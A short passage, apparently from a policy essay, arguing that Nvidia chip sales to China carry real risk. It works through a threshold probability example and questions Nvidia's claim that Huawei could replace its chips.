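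If China needed somewhere between zero and a million more chips to train a certain model, and every number in that range was equally likely, a sale of 100,000 would have a 10% chance of being enough. That chance is too high to ignore for a model that could attack hospitals or power grids. Running copies of the model has no such threshold, so each additional chip helps at least a little.

Nvidia probably knows as much as anyone about how quickly Huawei could replace its chips, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The replaceability defence therefore depends on Nvidia's candour. The defence also doesn't excuse Nvidia for keeping quiet, because although Huawei might supply a Chinese customer that Nvidia turned away, it would not warn the Commerce Department about that customer.
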